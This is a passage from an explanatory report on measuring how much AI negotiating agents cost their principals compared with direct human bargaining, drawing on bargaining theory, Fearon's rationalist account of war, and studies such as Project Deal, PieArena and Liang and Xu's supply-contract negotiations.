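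This line is their Pareto frontier. At any point below it, they have wasted part of the season. The sum u₁ + 2u₂ is the number of weeks the stall is open, so an outcome of (5, 3) means 11 weeks of trading and one lost week.

### Five ways to pick a point

The *utilitarian maximum* is the outcome with the largest total utility. On the frontier the total is 12 − u₂, so it is largest when Ben's utility, u₂, is as small as possible. This happens when they sell bread all season, which gives (8, 2).

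The Pareto bound from the chip-trading experiments is also at (8, 2), because that deal leaves neither principal below the disagreement point. If Ben could get 2.5 from another job, he would refuse it, and the bound would move to (7, 2.5).

The *Nash solution* maximises the product of the two gains over the disagreement point. On the frontier the product is (12 − 2u₂) × u₂, which is highest when 12 − 4u₂ = 0, so Ben gets 3 and Ann gets 6. Nine weeks of bread and three of cheese produce this result.

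The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* gives both principals the same fraction of the most they could each get. Ann could get at most 8 and Ben at most 6. If each gets a fraction k, then 8k + 2 × 6k = 12, so k is 0.6 and the outcome is (4.8, 3.6).

The *egalitarian solution* gives both the same gain, which is 4 each.

| Baseline | Ann, Ben | Joint surplus | Compares utility between people? |
|---|---|---|---|
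| Utilitarian maximum | 8, 2 | 10 | Yes |
| Pareto bound | 8, 2 | 10 | Yes |
| Nash | 6, 3 | 9 | No |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 4.8, 3.6 | 8.4 | No |
| Egalitarian | 4, 4 | 8 | Yes |

The last column matters because utilities have no natural unit. If we multiply all of Ben's utilities by 3, his preferences stay the same, but the total utility is now 18 for a season of cheese and 14 for a season of bread. The utilitarian maximum therefore changes from all bread to all cheese, while the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions divide the weeks as before. When the principals care only about money, dollars can serve as the common unit. In the first bicycle sale, the utilitarian maximum doesn't single out a price, but the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give $700.

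### What the rules assume

Nash assumed that both bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. He then showed that only the product rule, which maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over no agreement, meets four conditions. The parties leave no joint gain unused, and a symmetric problem has a symmetric solution. The agreement also stays the same if either party's utility is measured in different units, or if options the parties would not have chosen are removed.

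The last condition is controversial. Suppose Ann and Ben had also planned to sell Ann's cakes, which over a full season would give her 12 and Ben nothing. Both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would then be (6, 3). If selling the cakes turns out to be impossible, (6, 3) is still available and remains the Nash solution, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to (4.8, 3.6) because the most Ann could get has dropped from 12 to 8. People can reasonably disagree about whether losing an option she would never have obtained should weaken her claim.

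Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced that condition with roughly this one: if new options let Ann have more at every level of utility for Ben, and the most Ben could get stays the same, Ann should not end up with less. The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose a new product would give Ann 5 and Ben 6 over a full season. The Nash solution moves from (6, 3) to (5, 6), so Ann loses even though her options have improved. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (6.1, 4.6), and both gain.

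Attitudes to risk also affect the result. Kıbrıs describes a candidate country negotiating with the European Union over a tariff between 0 and 1, where the candidate wants a high tariff and the EU a low one. If neither side minds risk, the Nash solution is a tariff of 1/2. If the candidate dislikes risk and its utility is the square root of the tariff, the solution falls to 1/3. This is plausible as a prediction, since cautious bargainers give way sooner, but few people would call it fair to give someone less for being cautious. Kıbrıs distinguishes between using a bargaining solution to describe what bargainers will do and using it as an arbitrator's advice, and an evaluator who wants a substitute for direct play needs a good description.

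### Scoring people and delegates

Suppose we know that Ann and Ben would have reached (5, 3) themselves after losing a week to arguments. Their delegates lose two weeks and reach (4, 3). The table measures losses in terms of joint surplus, and the joint surplus is 8 for the people and 7 for the delegates.

| Baseline | Inherited loss | Delegation loss | Delegates' share of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
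| Utilitarian maximum or Pareto bound | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| Nash | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.4 | 1 | 71% |
| Egalitarian | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Only the inherited loss depends on the ideal, so the delegation loss is the same in every row. An evaluator who didn't know the human outcome would know only the sum of the two losses, which ranges from 1 to 3, and couldn't tell how much of it the delegates caused.

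The baseline also affects who appears to have lost. Compared with the Nash solution, the people's own deal gives Ann 1 less and Ben no less. Compared with the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, it gives Ann 0.2 more and Ben 0.6 less.

Adding Ann's and Ben's utilities assumes that they are comparable, an assumption the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions were meant to avoid. The evaluator can instead score each outcome by the quantity that the chosen solution maximises. The Nash product is at most 18. The people reach 15 and the delegates reach 12, so the inherited and delegation losses are both 3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution compares the fraction of their best hope that Ann and Ben each get, and maximises the smaller one. That smaller fraction is at most 60%, and it is 50% for both the people and the delegates because Ben gets half of his best hope in each case. By this measure there is no delegation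 loss, even though the delegates leave Ann one point worse off. An evaluator should therefore always report each principal's gain next to any combined score.

The delegates' outcome can't rank above direct play under any rule here, because Ann gets less and Ben gets no more. The choice of rule affects the ranking when one principal gains and the other loses. If the delegates had reached (4, 3.8), the total would have fallen from 8 to 7.8, but the Nash product would have risen from 15 to 15.2.

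### When the principals disagree about what is fair

Suppose Ann believes in the Nash solution and tells her delegate to accept nothing below 6. Ben believes in the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and tells his to accept nothing below 3.6. Meeting both demands would take 6 + 2 × 3.6 = 13.2 weeks, but the season has only 12. So the delegates will fail to agree even if both are perfectly faithful, and both principals will get 0.

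The joint surplus is then 9 short of the Nash solution and 8.4 short of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. If Ann and Ben would have insisted on the same minimums in person, all of this loss is inherited. The gap shows only that much better agreements existed. Better delegates would not recover any of the loss, because the principals have ruled out every agreement that their delegates could reach. But if Ann and Ben would have relented face to face and settled at (5, 3), delegation has reduced their joint surplus by 8. That would be an instruction loss, since the delegates did what they were told.

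*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) calls this kind of clash *normative disagreement*. Its simplest example is a game in which two players each choose B or S. If both choose B they get 4 and 1, if both choose S they get 2 each, and if they choose differently they get nothing. B has the higher total, while S gives equal payoffs. Tossing a coin to decide which one both play gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest Nash product. Each of the three options can be defended on a reasonable principle, but two players who follow different principles may end up with nothing.

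Stastny and colleagues trained simple learning agents separately and then paired them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, the pairs usually cooperated. In games with several fair but conflicting outcomes, performance fell slightly when both agents had learned the same fairness rule and sharply when they had learned different ones. In one game, some agents treated a partner's different fairness rule as cheating and punished it.

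To score these games without favouring one idea of fairness, the researchers calculated how close each outcome came to the best possible value under each rule and kept the highest figure. An outcome that is ideal under any one rule gets the maximum score, so only a failure to coordinate lowers the score. This is a sensible choice when the principals disagree.

Agents that could switch between fairness rules did much better, and failed to coordinate only when they had no rule in common. But flexibility can be exploited. If Ann lets her delegate accept either solution and Ben insists on his, they end up at (4.8, 3.6). This is far better for Ann than no deal, but it gives her a reason to insist on her own solution next time.

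The agents in these experiments were much simpler than language models, and they knew each other's payoffs. How to classify a failure also depends on who chose the fairness rules. If two firms deliberately give their agents different rules, a resulting failure may be inherited, depending on what the firms would have done without agents. If the agents picked up the rules in training and the firms never thought about them, the failure is a delegation loss.

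### Why full efficiency is too strict

The bargaining solutions above leave no joint gain unused, but real principals usually hide their limits from each other. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that this secrecy can make full efficiency impossible. In their model, a seller and a buyer each privately know what an object is worth to them. The two values are independent and can fall anywhere within overlapping ranges. Both people are risk-neutral, either can refuse to take part, and nobody subsidises them. Under these conditions, no set of bargaining rules has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

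Both sides gain by exaggerating. A seller who would take $650 can ask for more and usually get it, but will sometimes lose the sale. Rules that make honesty worthwhile must give each side enough of the gain from trade that it has no reason to exaggerate, but the two shares add up to more than the trade creates.

Suppose the owner's and buyer's values for the bicycle are each equally likely to be anywhere between $600 and $800. If every worthwhile sale took place, the average gain would be $33.33, counting pairs with no worthwhile sale as zero. The outside subsidy needed to make this possible also averages $33.33.

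The *second-best* baseline is the highest average gain that self-interested bargainers can reach without a subsidy. In this example, the best rules produce a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $50. About 44% of the worthwhile sales fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the average gain is still $28.13, or 84% of the maximum.

A simple procedure achieves this. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. If we rescale the values v₁ and v₂ to run from 0 to 1, then in equilibrium

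seller's price = ⅔v₁ + ¼, buyer's price = ⅔v₂ + 1/12

A seller with a minimum of $650 asks for $683 and a buyer with a maximum of $750 offers $717, so they trade at $700. If the seller's minimum is $680 and the buyer's maximum is $720, the seller asks for $703 and the buyer offers $697, so the sale fails. They lose a joint gain of $40, although neither has made a mistake. If delegates lose a sale this way, the loss may well be inherited. Part of the chip traders' shortfall from the Pareto bound was probably unavoidable for the same reason.

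The second-best figure is an average over many pairs, so it can't be used to judge whether a particular sale should have gone through. Delegates could also beat it by telling each other their true limits, which would let them complete every worthwhile sale. But a delegate this open would let any counterpart that lied take advantage of its principal.

The theorem also has exceptions, and experimenters can easily run into them. In an example by Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade, so full efficiency is a fair standard in that case. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that efficient trade can also be possible when people's willingness to pay depends on their wealth, a possibility the original theorem excludes by assumption.

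### Costly conflict between rational parties

In the bicycle example, a failed sale leaves both owners where they started. Other disputes, such as strikes, lawsuits and wars, cost the parties money while they last. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational parties would pay these costs. In his example, two sides must divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight therefore wastes $40 and is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

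Suppose a prize is worth 1, side A would win a fight for it with probability p, and fighting would cost the two sides c_A and c_B. If both sides are risk-neutral, they prefer a peaceful settlement to fighting whenever it gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. Because the costs are positive, such settlements always exist if the sides can divide the prize freely. So showing that both sides had something to gain from fighting doesn't explain why they fought.

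Fearon finds two convincing explanations. One is private information combined with a reason to misrepresent it. If both sides are sure they would win, each values fighting at $80, and no division of $100 satisfies both. They could correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so neither can believe the other. The other explanation is that the parties can't commit themselves. A settlement may suit both today but fail because one of them will have a reason to break it later.

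He is less convinced by a third explanation, that the parties can't divide what they are fighting over. They can usually add a payment, take turns or draw lots, and he notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Bargaining solutions also normally assume that the parties can mix agreements. If Ann and Ben had to choose one product for the whole season, they could reach an average of (6, 3) only by drawing lots, with a three-in-four chance of bread. If they refuse to gamble, the evaluator should not use (6, 3) as their baseline.

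Rational principals can thus produce a large and damaging conflict without any delegates, and the losses are then inherited. But Fearon treats each state as a single actor and deliberately sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while their citizens suffer the harm. If we think of those leaders as the citizens' delegates, such a war is largely a delegation loss.

### Measuring agents against an equilibrium

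Liang and Xu made the most detailed comparison of AI agents with an equilibrium. They ran 9,840 negotiations between agents using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate the quantity and the total payment. Average demand is either 80 or 40 units. The buyer knows which, but the seller considers both equally likely. The agents alternate offers for up to ten rounds, and both earn nothing if they fail to agree.

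The *first-best surplus* is the largest total profit that the contract could produce. It is about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low. Delay reduces what the agents earn. Each agent has a *discount factor* δ between 0 and 1, and a profit agreed in round τ counts as

δ^(τ − 1) × profit

A deal in the third round is worth 81% of the same deal in the first to an agent with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, and 16% to an agent with a δ of 0.4. Both agents know both discount factors.

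The baseline is a *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and updates them correctly as offers arrive. When the buyer makes the first offer, the two sides settle in the first round. When the seller does, a high-demand buyer accepts at once, and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts. The baseline draws on a 2015 model by Feng, Lai and Lu that covers only negotiations the seller opens, so Liang and Xu derived the buyer-first case themselves.

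The table shows the results when each model negotiated with a copy of itself.

| | Equilibrium | All agents | Strongest models | Weakest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Average rounds | 1.25 | 2.98 | 3.25 | 2.75 |
| First-best surplus before delay costs | 100% | 95.4% | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| First-best surplus after delay costs | 96.4% | 66.2% | 65.3% | 65.4% |

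Before delay costs, the agents fell 4.6 percentage points short. Poor contract terms account for 2.9 points, failed negotiations for 1.1, and deals that lost money for one side for 0.6. The weakest models accepted such deals in 19.2% of their negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Nearly all of these deals came from two older models that can't reason before answering.

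Losses from delay were far larger, at 21% to 34% of the first-best surplus depending on the discount factors. This range compares the agents' results before and after those losses, so it doesn't measure their gap from the equilibrium. The equilibrium also loses 3.6% to delay, and the overall gap between the agents and the equilibrium after delay losses is 30.2 points.

Part of the delay came from the opening offers. Buyers who went first proposed close to 80 or 40 units, depending on their demand. Sellers who went first proposed about 60, which was wrong for both kinds of buyer.

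If people negotiating directly would play the equilibrium, the inherited loss is 3.6 points and the delegation loss is 30.2. But people don't negotiate exactly as an equilibrium predicts. Liang and Xu cite experiments by Davis and Hyndman in which people bargaining over supply contracts with private information usually agreed with little delay. This suggests much of the delay is specific to the agents. To measure how much, we would need people to play this version of the game.

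### Who gets the surplus

Models from different companies divided the surplus very differently. When a model negotiated with its own copy, buyers received an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Shares also differed by company when the strongest models negotiated with each other. Gemini 3 Pro took 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Qwen3-Max kept 27% as a seller. When two companies' models swapped roles, the buyer's share changed by 7 to 18 percentage points.

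These differences don't show up in the joint surplus, since all three pairings of these models captured more than 95% of the first-best surplus before delay costs. Liang and Xu don't know what in the models' training caused the differences, and they expect the exact shares to change as companies update their models.

In the equilibrium, the more patient side gets nearly all of the shared profit, because the other side loses more by waiting. A buyer with a discount factor (δ) of 0.4 should get about 13% against a seller with 0.9, and about 91% if the factors are reversed. The agents acting as buyers got 40% and 71%. Measured against the equilibrium, the patient side loses at least 20 points in both cases. But many people would hesitate to take 91% of a shared profit, so the loss might be smaller measured against direct play.

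### Patience when a round takes seconds

The large cost of delay depends on discount factors that the experimenters wrote into the prompts. In classical bargaining theory, the discount factor δ represents a person's real cost of waiting for the next offer, but two AI agents can exchange offers in seconds. Suppose a firm values money a year from now 10% less than money today. If a round takes ten seconds, waiting one more round costs the firm less than a hundredth of a cent on a $2,160 contract. A δ of 0.9 would mean the firm loses 10% of the contract's value every ten seconds.

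Liang and Xu therefore describe their results after delay costs as a stress test. They distinguish *strategic patience*, the discount factor in the agent's prompt, from *economic patience*, the principal's real cost of delay. Rounds can be expensive for reasons unrelated to computing time. If a manager takes a day to approve each counteroffer, the agents' 1.73 extra rounds add about 1.7 days. If the contract loses 1% of its value per day, that delay costs about 1.7% of its value. A δ of 0.9 would be realistic if each extra round carried a 10% risk that the talks collapse, but the experiments don't measure that risk.

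The ranking of the models depends on whether delay costs are counted. Before delay costs, Qwen3-Max captured 98.7% of the first-best surplus, but it took 3.75 rounds on average, and after delay costs it ranked last with 50.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller model, captured the same 98.7% in 2.45 rounds and kept 79.3% after delay costs. For a principal who doesn't mind waiting a few more seconds, the two models created surplus equally well.

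Leaving discounting out of the prompt also changes what the agents do. Agents told nothing about discounting took 4.02 rounds, compared with 3.39 for agents told that both sides had a δ of 0.9, while the surplus before losses from delay was about the same. But leaving it out removes part of the evaluator's baseline, because the theory predicts how the parties will divide the surplus only if they lose something by waiting.

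Principals can also set the prompted patience strategically, like the owners who wanted managers to act as if production were cheaper than it was. Liang and Xu varied one agent's prompted δ between 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 and calculated its principal's profit using the principal's real δ. When the real δ was 0.9, all nine models did best on average as sellers if the prompt gave the true value, but five did better as buyers if it gave a lower one. When the real δ was 0.7, seven did best as sellers if the prompt gave 0.9.

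When the real δ was 0.9, choosing the best setting gained buyers about $75 on average and sellers about $18. These figures are probably too high, because Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings and measured its advantage on the same data, so chance differences count as gains. They also kept the other side's prompt fixed at 0.9 and told both agents both values. If both principals exaggerated their patience, or neither agent could see the other's prompt, the best settings might differ. An evaluator should therefore record both the patience stated in the prompt and the principal's real cost of delay, and calculate losses from the real cost.

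## Swapping delegates while the principals stay the same

An evaluator with a baseline can measure how much one delegate harms its principals. To find out whether another delegate would harm them less, and for which principals, she needs a *crossed design*, which pairs every set of principals with every kind of delegate.

The table gives invented results from such an experiment. The conflict rate is the percentage of negotiations in which two principals miss a deal that would have suited them both. Principals are compatible if they want mostly the same things and opposed if they want mostly different things, though some deals would still suit two opposed principals.

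| Invented conflict rates | Direct play | Delegate X | Delegate Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible principals | 10% | 12% | 30% |
| Opposed principals | 40% | 42% | 45% |

Delegate X adds 2 percentage points to the conflict rate in both rows. Delegate Y adds 20 points for compatible principals and 5 for opposed ones, so it does most of its harm where interests are compatible. Conflict under Y is still most common between opposed principals because their rate would have been 40% without it. Someone who saw only Y's column might mistake this for Y having trouble with hard cases.

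Y reduces success more for compatible principals than for opposed ones, even after accounting for opposed principals having fewer successes to lose. Compatible principals succeed in 90 of 100 direct negotiations but only 70 when Y negotiates, a fall of 22%. For opposed principals, Y reduces successes from 60 to 55, a fall of 8%. This may be because Y treats every negotiation as a contest and hides information that compatible principals would have shared.

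Y's average score depends heavily on which principals the evaluator includes. If 80% of the test cases involve compatible principals, Y adds 17 points of conflict on average. If only 20% do, it adds 8. A benchmark of hard negotiations would therefore miss most of the harm Y could do among colleagues arranging a meeting.

### Dividing a rise between principals and delegates

Suppose a firm has used delegate X for dealings between its departments, whose interests are compatible. It then starts dealing with outside suppliers, whose interests are opposed to its own, and uses delegate Y for this. Its conflict rate is 12% in the old dealings and 45% in the new ones. The share of the 33-point rise that we attribute to the principals depends on whether we change the principals or the delegate first.

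| Order of the changes | Conflict rate | Due to principals | Due to delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principals, then delegates | 12% → 42% → 45% | 30 points | 3 points |
| Delegates, then principals | 12% → 30% → 45% | 15 points | 18 points |
| Average of both orders | | 22.5 points | 10.5 points |

The last row uses *Shapley averaging*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. It averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders in which the factors can be changed. With three factors, such as principals, instructions and models, there are six orders, and the evaluator needs results for at least eight combinations.

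The order matters because the effects of the two changes overlap. Opposed principals alone add 30 points and Y alone adds 18, but together they add only 33 rather than 48. Some negotiations would fail with either change, and those failures count only once when both changes are made. Shapley averaging subtracts half of the 15-point overlap from each factor's effect. This treats the factors alike, but it is a convention that the data don't require.

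A firm making a decision usually needs the result for one particular order. If it will keep dealing with suppliers, replacing Y with X would reduce conflict by 3 points. If it used Y between its own departments, conflict would rise by 18 points. The average of 10.5 points applies to neither case. It also differs from the delegation loss, which for opposed principals with Y is 45 − 40 = 5 points.

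### A share of variance is not a share of blame

Researchers often report how much of the variation in outcomes each factor explains. If the four combinations with X and Y are equally common, the principals explain about 75% of the variance among the combinations and the delegates about 16%, with the rest due to the overlap. Shapley averaging attributes 32% of the rise to the delegates, twice their share of the variance. The shares differ because variance uses squared differences. The principals' effect of 22.5 points is about twice the delegates' effect of 10.5, but its square is 4.6 times as large.

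These shares also depend on who is in the sample, which is a more serious problem. If everyone uses delegate Y, the delegate explains none of the variance, although it still triples the conflict rate among compatible principals. If all the principals are compatible and half use each delegate, the delegate explains all of the variance between the groups. Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, found that the relative influence of human and AI characteristics differed between simulated and real users.

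A factor can also explain a lot of variance without anyone being at fault. For example, principals with opposed goals fail more often than principals with compatible ones, but they have done nothing wrong by wanting different things.

### Replacing one delegate or all of them

An evaluator who replaces only one delegate learns what its principal would gain by switching. *TERMS-Bench* does this by giving every agent under test the same cases, with the same price limits and random numbers. The counterpart is a fixed program that decides what to offer and when to accept or leave, and a language model only puts these decisions into words. A better result must therefore come from the new agent. But the advantage is measured against that program, and it may disappear once the other side upgrades its agent too.

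Replacing every delegate shows the effect on the principals as a group. This can differ from the effect of replacing one principal's delegate on that principal, because one principal's gain may be another's loss. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a study in which buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they did when the agents were equally capable. A buyer who upgrades to an equally capable agent saves this money at the seller's expense.

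An evaluator who replaces all the delegates can have copies of one model negotiate with each other or mix different models. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) did both, using exercises from business-school negotiation courses. In one exercise, a recruiter and a candidate negotiate several terms of a job offer. Twenty-three pairs of students did this exercise, and then copies of each model did it 20 times. The study also tested each model with added software that tracks the talks and plans each round. The table shows the average share of the maximum joint surplus.

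| Negotiators | Without added software | With added software |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of students | 0.874 | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

The students fell 12.6 points short of the maximum, which is the inherited loss. Without the software, the delegation loss was 7.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and −8.6 for GPT-5. With the software, no model did significantly worse than the students. It made less difference to the strongest models, which already did well without it.

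The baseline is demanding in some ways, since these students were at the end of a negotiation course. But the researchers had used the same exercise to screen models and kept only those that could complete it with a valid deal. This screening removed the worst delegates, so the comparison probably understates the loss from choosing a model at random.

For mixed pairs, each model faced every other model six times in each role. The researchers then estimated each model's skill from its share of the surplus. If model i negotiates with model j, its expected share is

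logistic(θᵢ − θⱼ + γx + φ)

Here θ is a model's skill, γx is the effect of who speaks first, and φ is the advantage of a particular role in that exercise. The logistic function turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. With no other advantages, equally skilled models get half each, and a skill gap of 0.4 gives the stronger model about 60%.

Swapping roles matters here because a model that always played the easier role would look more skilled than it is. The formula gives each model a single level of skill, so it can't describe an agent that does well only against opponents with a particular weakness. It also ranks models by the share they win, so a high-ranking model may still create little value for the two sides to share.

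### Repeated runs and identical cases

A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so the evaluator has to repeat each negotiation to see how much results vary by chance. Smaller effects require more repeats. With the invented rates above, the evaluator needs about 60 negotiations with Y and 60 in direct play for an 80% chance of detecting Y's 20-point effect on compatible principals at the usual 5% significance level. For the same chance of detecting X's 2-point effect, she needs about 3,800 with X and 3,800 in direct play.

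Liang and Xu ran each condition 15 times per model in their main experiment. One failure in 15 changes the conflict rate by almost 7 percentage points, so a single condition gives little evidence about small effects. However, they had 16 conditions and could average over 240 negotiations per model. *AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) used only three random seeds per model, but its results varied much less between runs than between models.

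Repeating the same case is no substitute for including more principals. Suppose a delegate's true effect varies between sets of principals with variance B, and chance adds variance W to each measurement. With m sets of principals and k runs for each, the variance of the estimated average effect is

B/m + W/(mk)

More runs per set of principals reduce only the second term. If B and W are both 100, 20 sets of principals with five runs each give a variance of 6, while 100 sets with one run each give a variance of 2 from the same number of measurements. Repeats are also harder to arrange in direct play because people remember the previous negotiation, while a model can start afresh.

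The evaluator can reduce the noise further by giving every delegate the same cases. If two delegates' results have equal variance σ² and correlation ρ, the difference between them has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs she needs.

Swapping delegates gives a fair comparison only if the cases stay the same. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament that ran for several days and restarted after crashes. The tournament's random seeds came from a Python function that gives different values each time a program starts, so a restart could produce a different market for the same day. The researchers found the error when two files recorded different outcomes for one day. Comparisons between agents at the same table were still valid because those agents shared one market whatever the seed. An evaluator who wants to compare agents across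 tables would do better to save the cases than to rely on a seed to recreate them.

Identical instructions are harder to define than identical cases, because the same wording may suit one model better than another. Liang and Xu therefore present the differences between providers as behaviour under a common prompt. An evaluator who holds the principals' utilities fixed, rather than their instructions, could just as reasonably give each model the prompt that works best for it.

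### Project Deal

Anthropic's Project Deal gave the same people different delegates to trade their real possessions. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each employee's answers shaped the instructions for their agents, which then traded in four separate markets at the same time.

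In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, and the employees didn't know which market was real until they had rated the results.

Anthropic could therefore compare the same person, with the same belongings and instructions, under both models.

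| Outcome | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of an item sold by Opus in one mixed market and by Haiku in the other | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Price received by a seller, all four markets | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid by a buyer, all four markets | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

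These differences are substantial relative to the median price of $12. When an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides used Opus. The estimates for all four markets compare prices of the same item, but they cover only completed sales. Anthropic notes that they may overstate the effect if Opus agents also found better trading partners.

The price effects are transfers between employees. The 2.07 extra deals could be a gain for everyone, but Opus agents may have won deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. Of the 782 deals in the four markets, the all-Opus market that led to real exchanges produced 186, slightly fewer than the average of 199 in the other three. One market is a weak test, but it shows no sign that giving everyone the better model increased trade.

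More deals are not always better for the principal. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic could measure prices exactly but not how much each deal was worth to the people involved.

The employees rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair and were not significantly more satisfied with those made by Opus. Anthropic also asked them to rank the markets by everything they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. That may be right, but the ranking is weak evidence for it, because at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

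Aggressive instructions had no detectable effect. Sellers who asked for tough bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic accounted for this, the difference was not significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others (p = 0.778). But the employees chose their own bargaining style, so this comparison changes the principals along with the instructions. A cleaner test would give the same person's agent a friendly prompt in one market and an aggressive one in another.

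The experiment has no market in which the employees traded for themselves, so it corresponds to the columns for X and Y in the invented table, without the column for direct play. Haiku sold the same items for $3.64 less than Opus, but the employees might have got more than Opus or less than Haiku. Colleagues might plausibly charge each other low prices, and one employee told Claude that it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". If people like him would have sold their belongings cheaply in person, Haiku's lower prices might not be a delegation loss.

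### One model and many principals

*Agentic Interactions*, by Imas, Lee and Misra, reverses this design by keeping the model the same and varying the principals. Participants wrote instructions for agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota Camry. Without a deal, the seller would trade in the car for $18,000 and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000 for another, so any agreement created a joint surplus of $4,000.

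Each participant wrote one prompt for a buyer and one for a seller, and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. The bonus was a thousandth of the average surplus their two agents won, so someone whose agents averaged half of the $4,000 would receive $2. The payment gave everyone the same goal, so differences in outcome should reflect how people pursued it, not what they wanted. Other participants negotiated the same sale with each other in real time, also for a bonus based on their surplus.

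The agents' results were, if anything, more spread out than people's, although a shared model might be expected to make outcomes more alike. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* puts the variance 16.5% higher with agents, so the standard deviation was about 8% higher. It reports that 299 people took part in the version with agents and 304 in the version without. It also reports that about 35% of the deals between people split the surplus equally, compared with 14% of those between agents. These second-hand figures call for some caution because eLLMo sells simulated customers and has a commercial interest in the idea that prompts matter.

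The joint surplus is $4,000 for every deal, however wide the spread, but a wider spread makes each individual's result depend more on who wrote the better prompt.

The prompt authors' personal characteristics, such as personality and demographics, explained about 16.9% of the variation in outcomes, although the agents had no information about these traits. Prompt embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning, explained 63%. According to eLLMo, the identities of the two authors together explained about 73%. Most of the differences between authors were therefore in the words they wrote, and the measured traits captured only a small part.

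These percentages don't measure how much harm the model did. Every agent ran on the same model, so a flaw that made every seller accept $500 too little would explain none of the variation. We would see it only by comparing the agents' average price with the average that people or another model negotiated.

Imas, Lee and Misra also report that better models made little difference. In Project Deal, the model mattered but the bargaining instructions apparently didn't. Anthropic acknowledges this tension, but the results may be compatible because the two experiments varied different things. Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write a full strategy, so the quality of the instructions could vary widely with the writer's skill. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed everyone in a similar way, which may have evened out differences in their ability to write prompts. Opus and Haiku may also differ more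 in capability than the models that Imas, Lee and Misra compared.

### Skill at writing instructions

Imas, Lee and Misra call the ability to instruct an AI agent effectively *machine fluency*. It is unclear whether a lack of it is the principal's failing or the delegate's. The principal wrote the poor prompt, and other people got better results from the same model. But a competent human agent told to "get the best deal possible" would ask what the client cared about, while the model might take the instruction as a reason to avoid conflict or finish quickly. Imas, Lee and Misra call the risk that an agent misreads an incomplete prompt *specification hazard*.

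When the principals' utilities are held fixed, a loss from a poorly worded prompt is part of the delegation loss. Running every prompt on several models would help show whether a delegation loss is an instruction loss or an execution loss. A prompt that does badly on all the models probably leaves out something important, but if it does badly on only one, the cause may be a weakness in that model.

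Even a very poor prompt doesn't prove that delegation hurt the person who wrote it. Suppose a woman's agent wins $1,000 of the surplus when the average agent wins $2,000. If she would have won $2,000 by haggling herself, delegation cost her $1,000. But if she is also a poor haggler and would have won $1,000, delegation cost her nothing, and her shortfall from the average is inherited.

We can't tell which is more common, because one group wrote prompts and another negotiated in person. Some evidence suggests that the two skills differ. eLLMo reports that women did worse than men as sellers when they negotiated directly, but that women's agents did better than men's in the same role. Measuring each person's delegation loss would require the same people to do both, with half writing their prompts first.

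### Prompts in a negotiation competition

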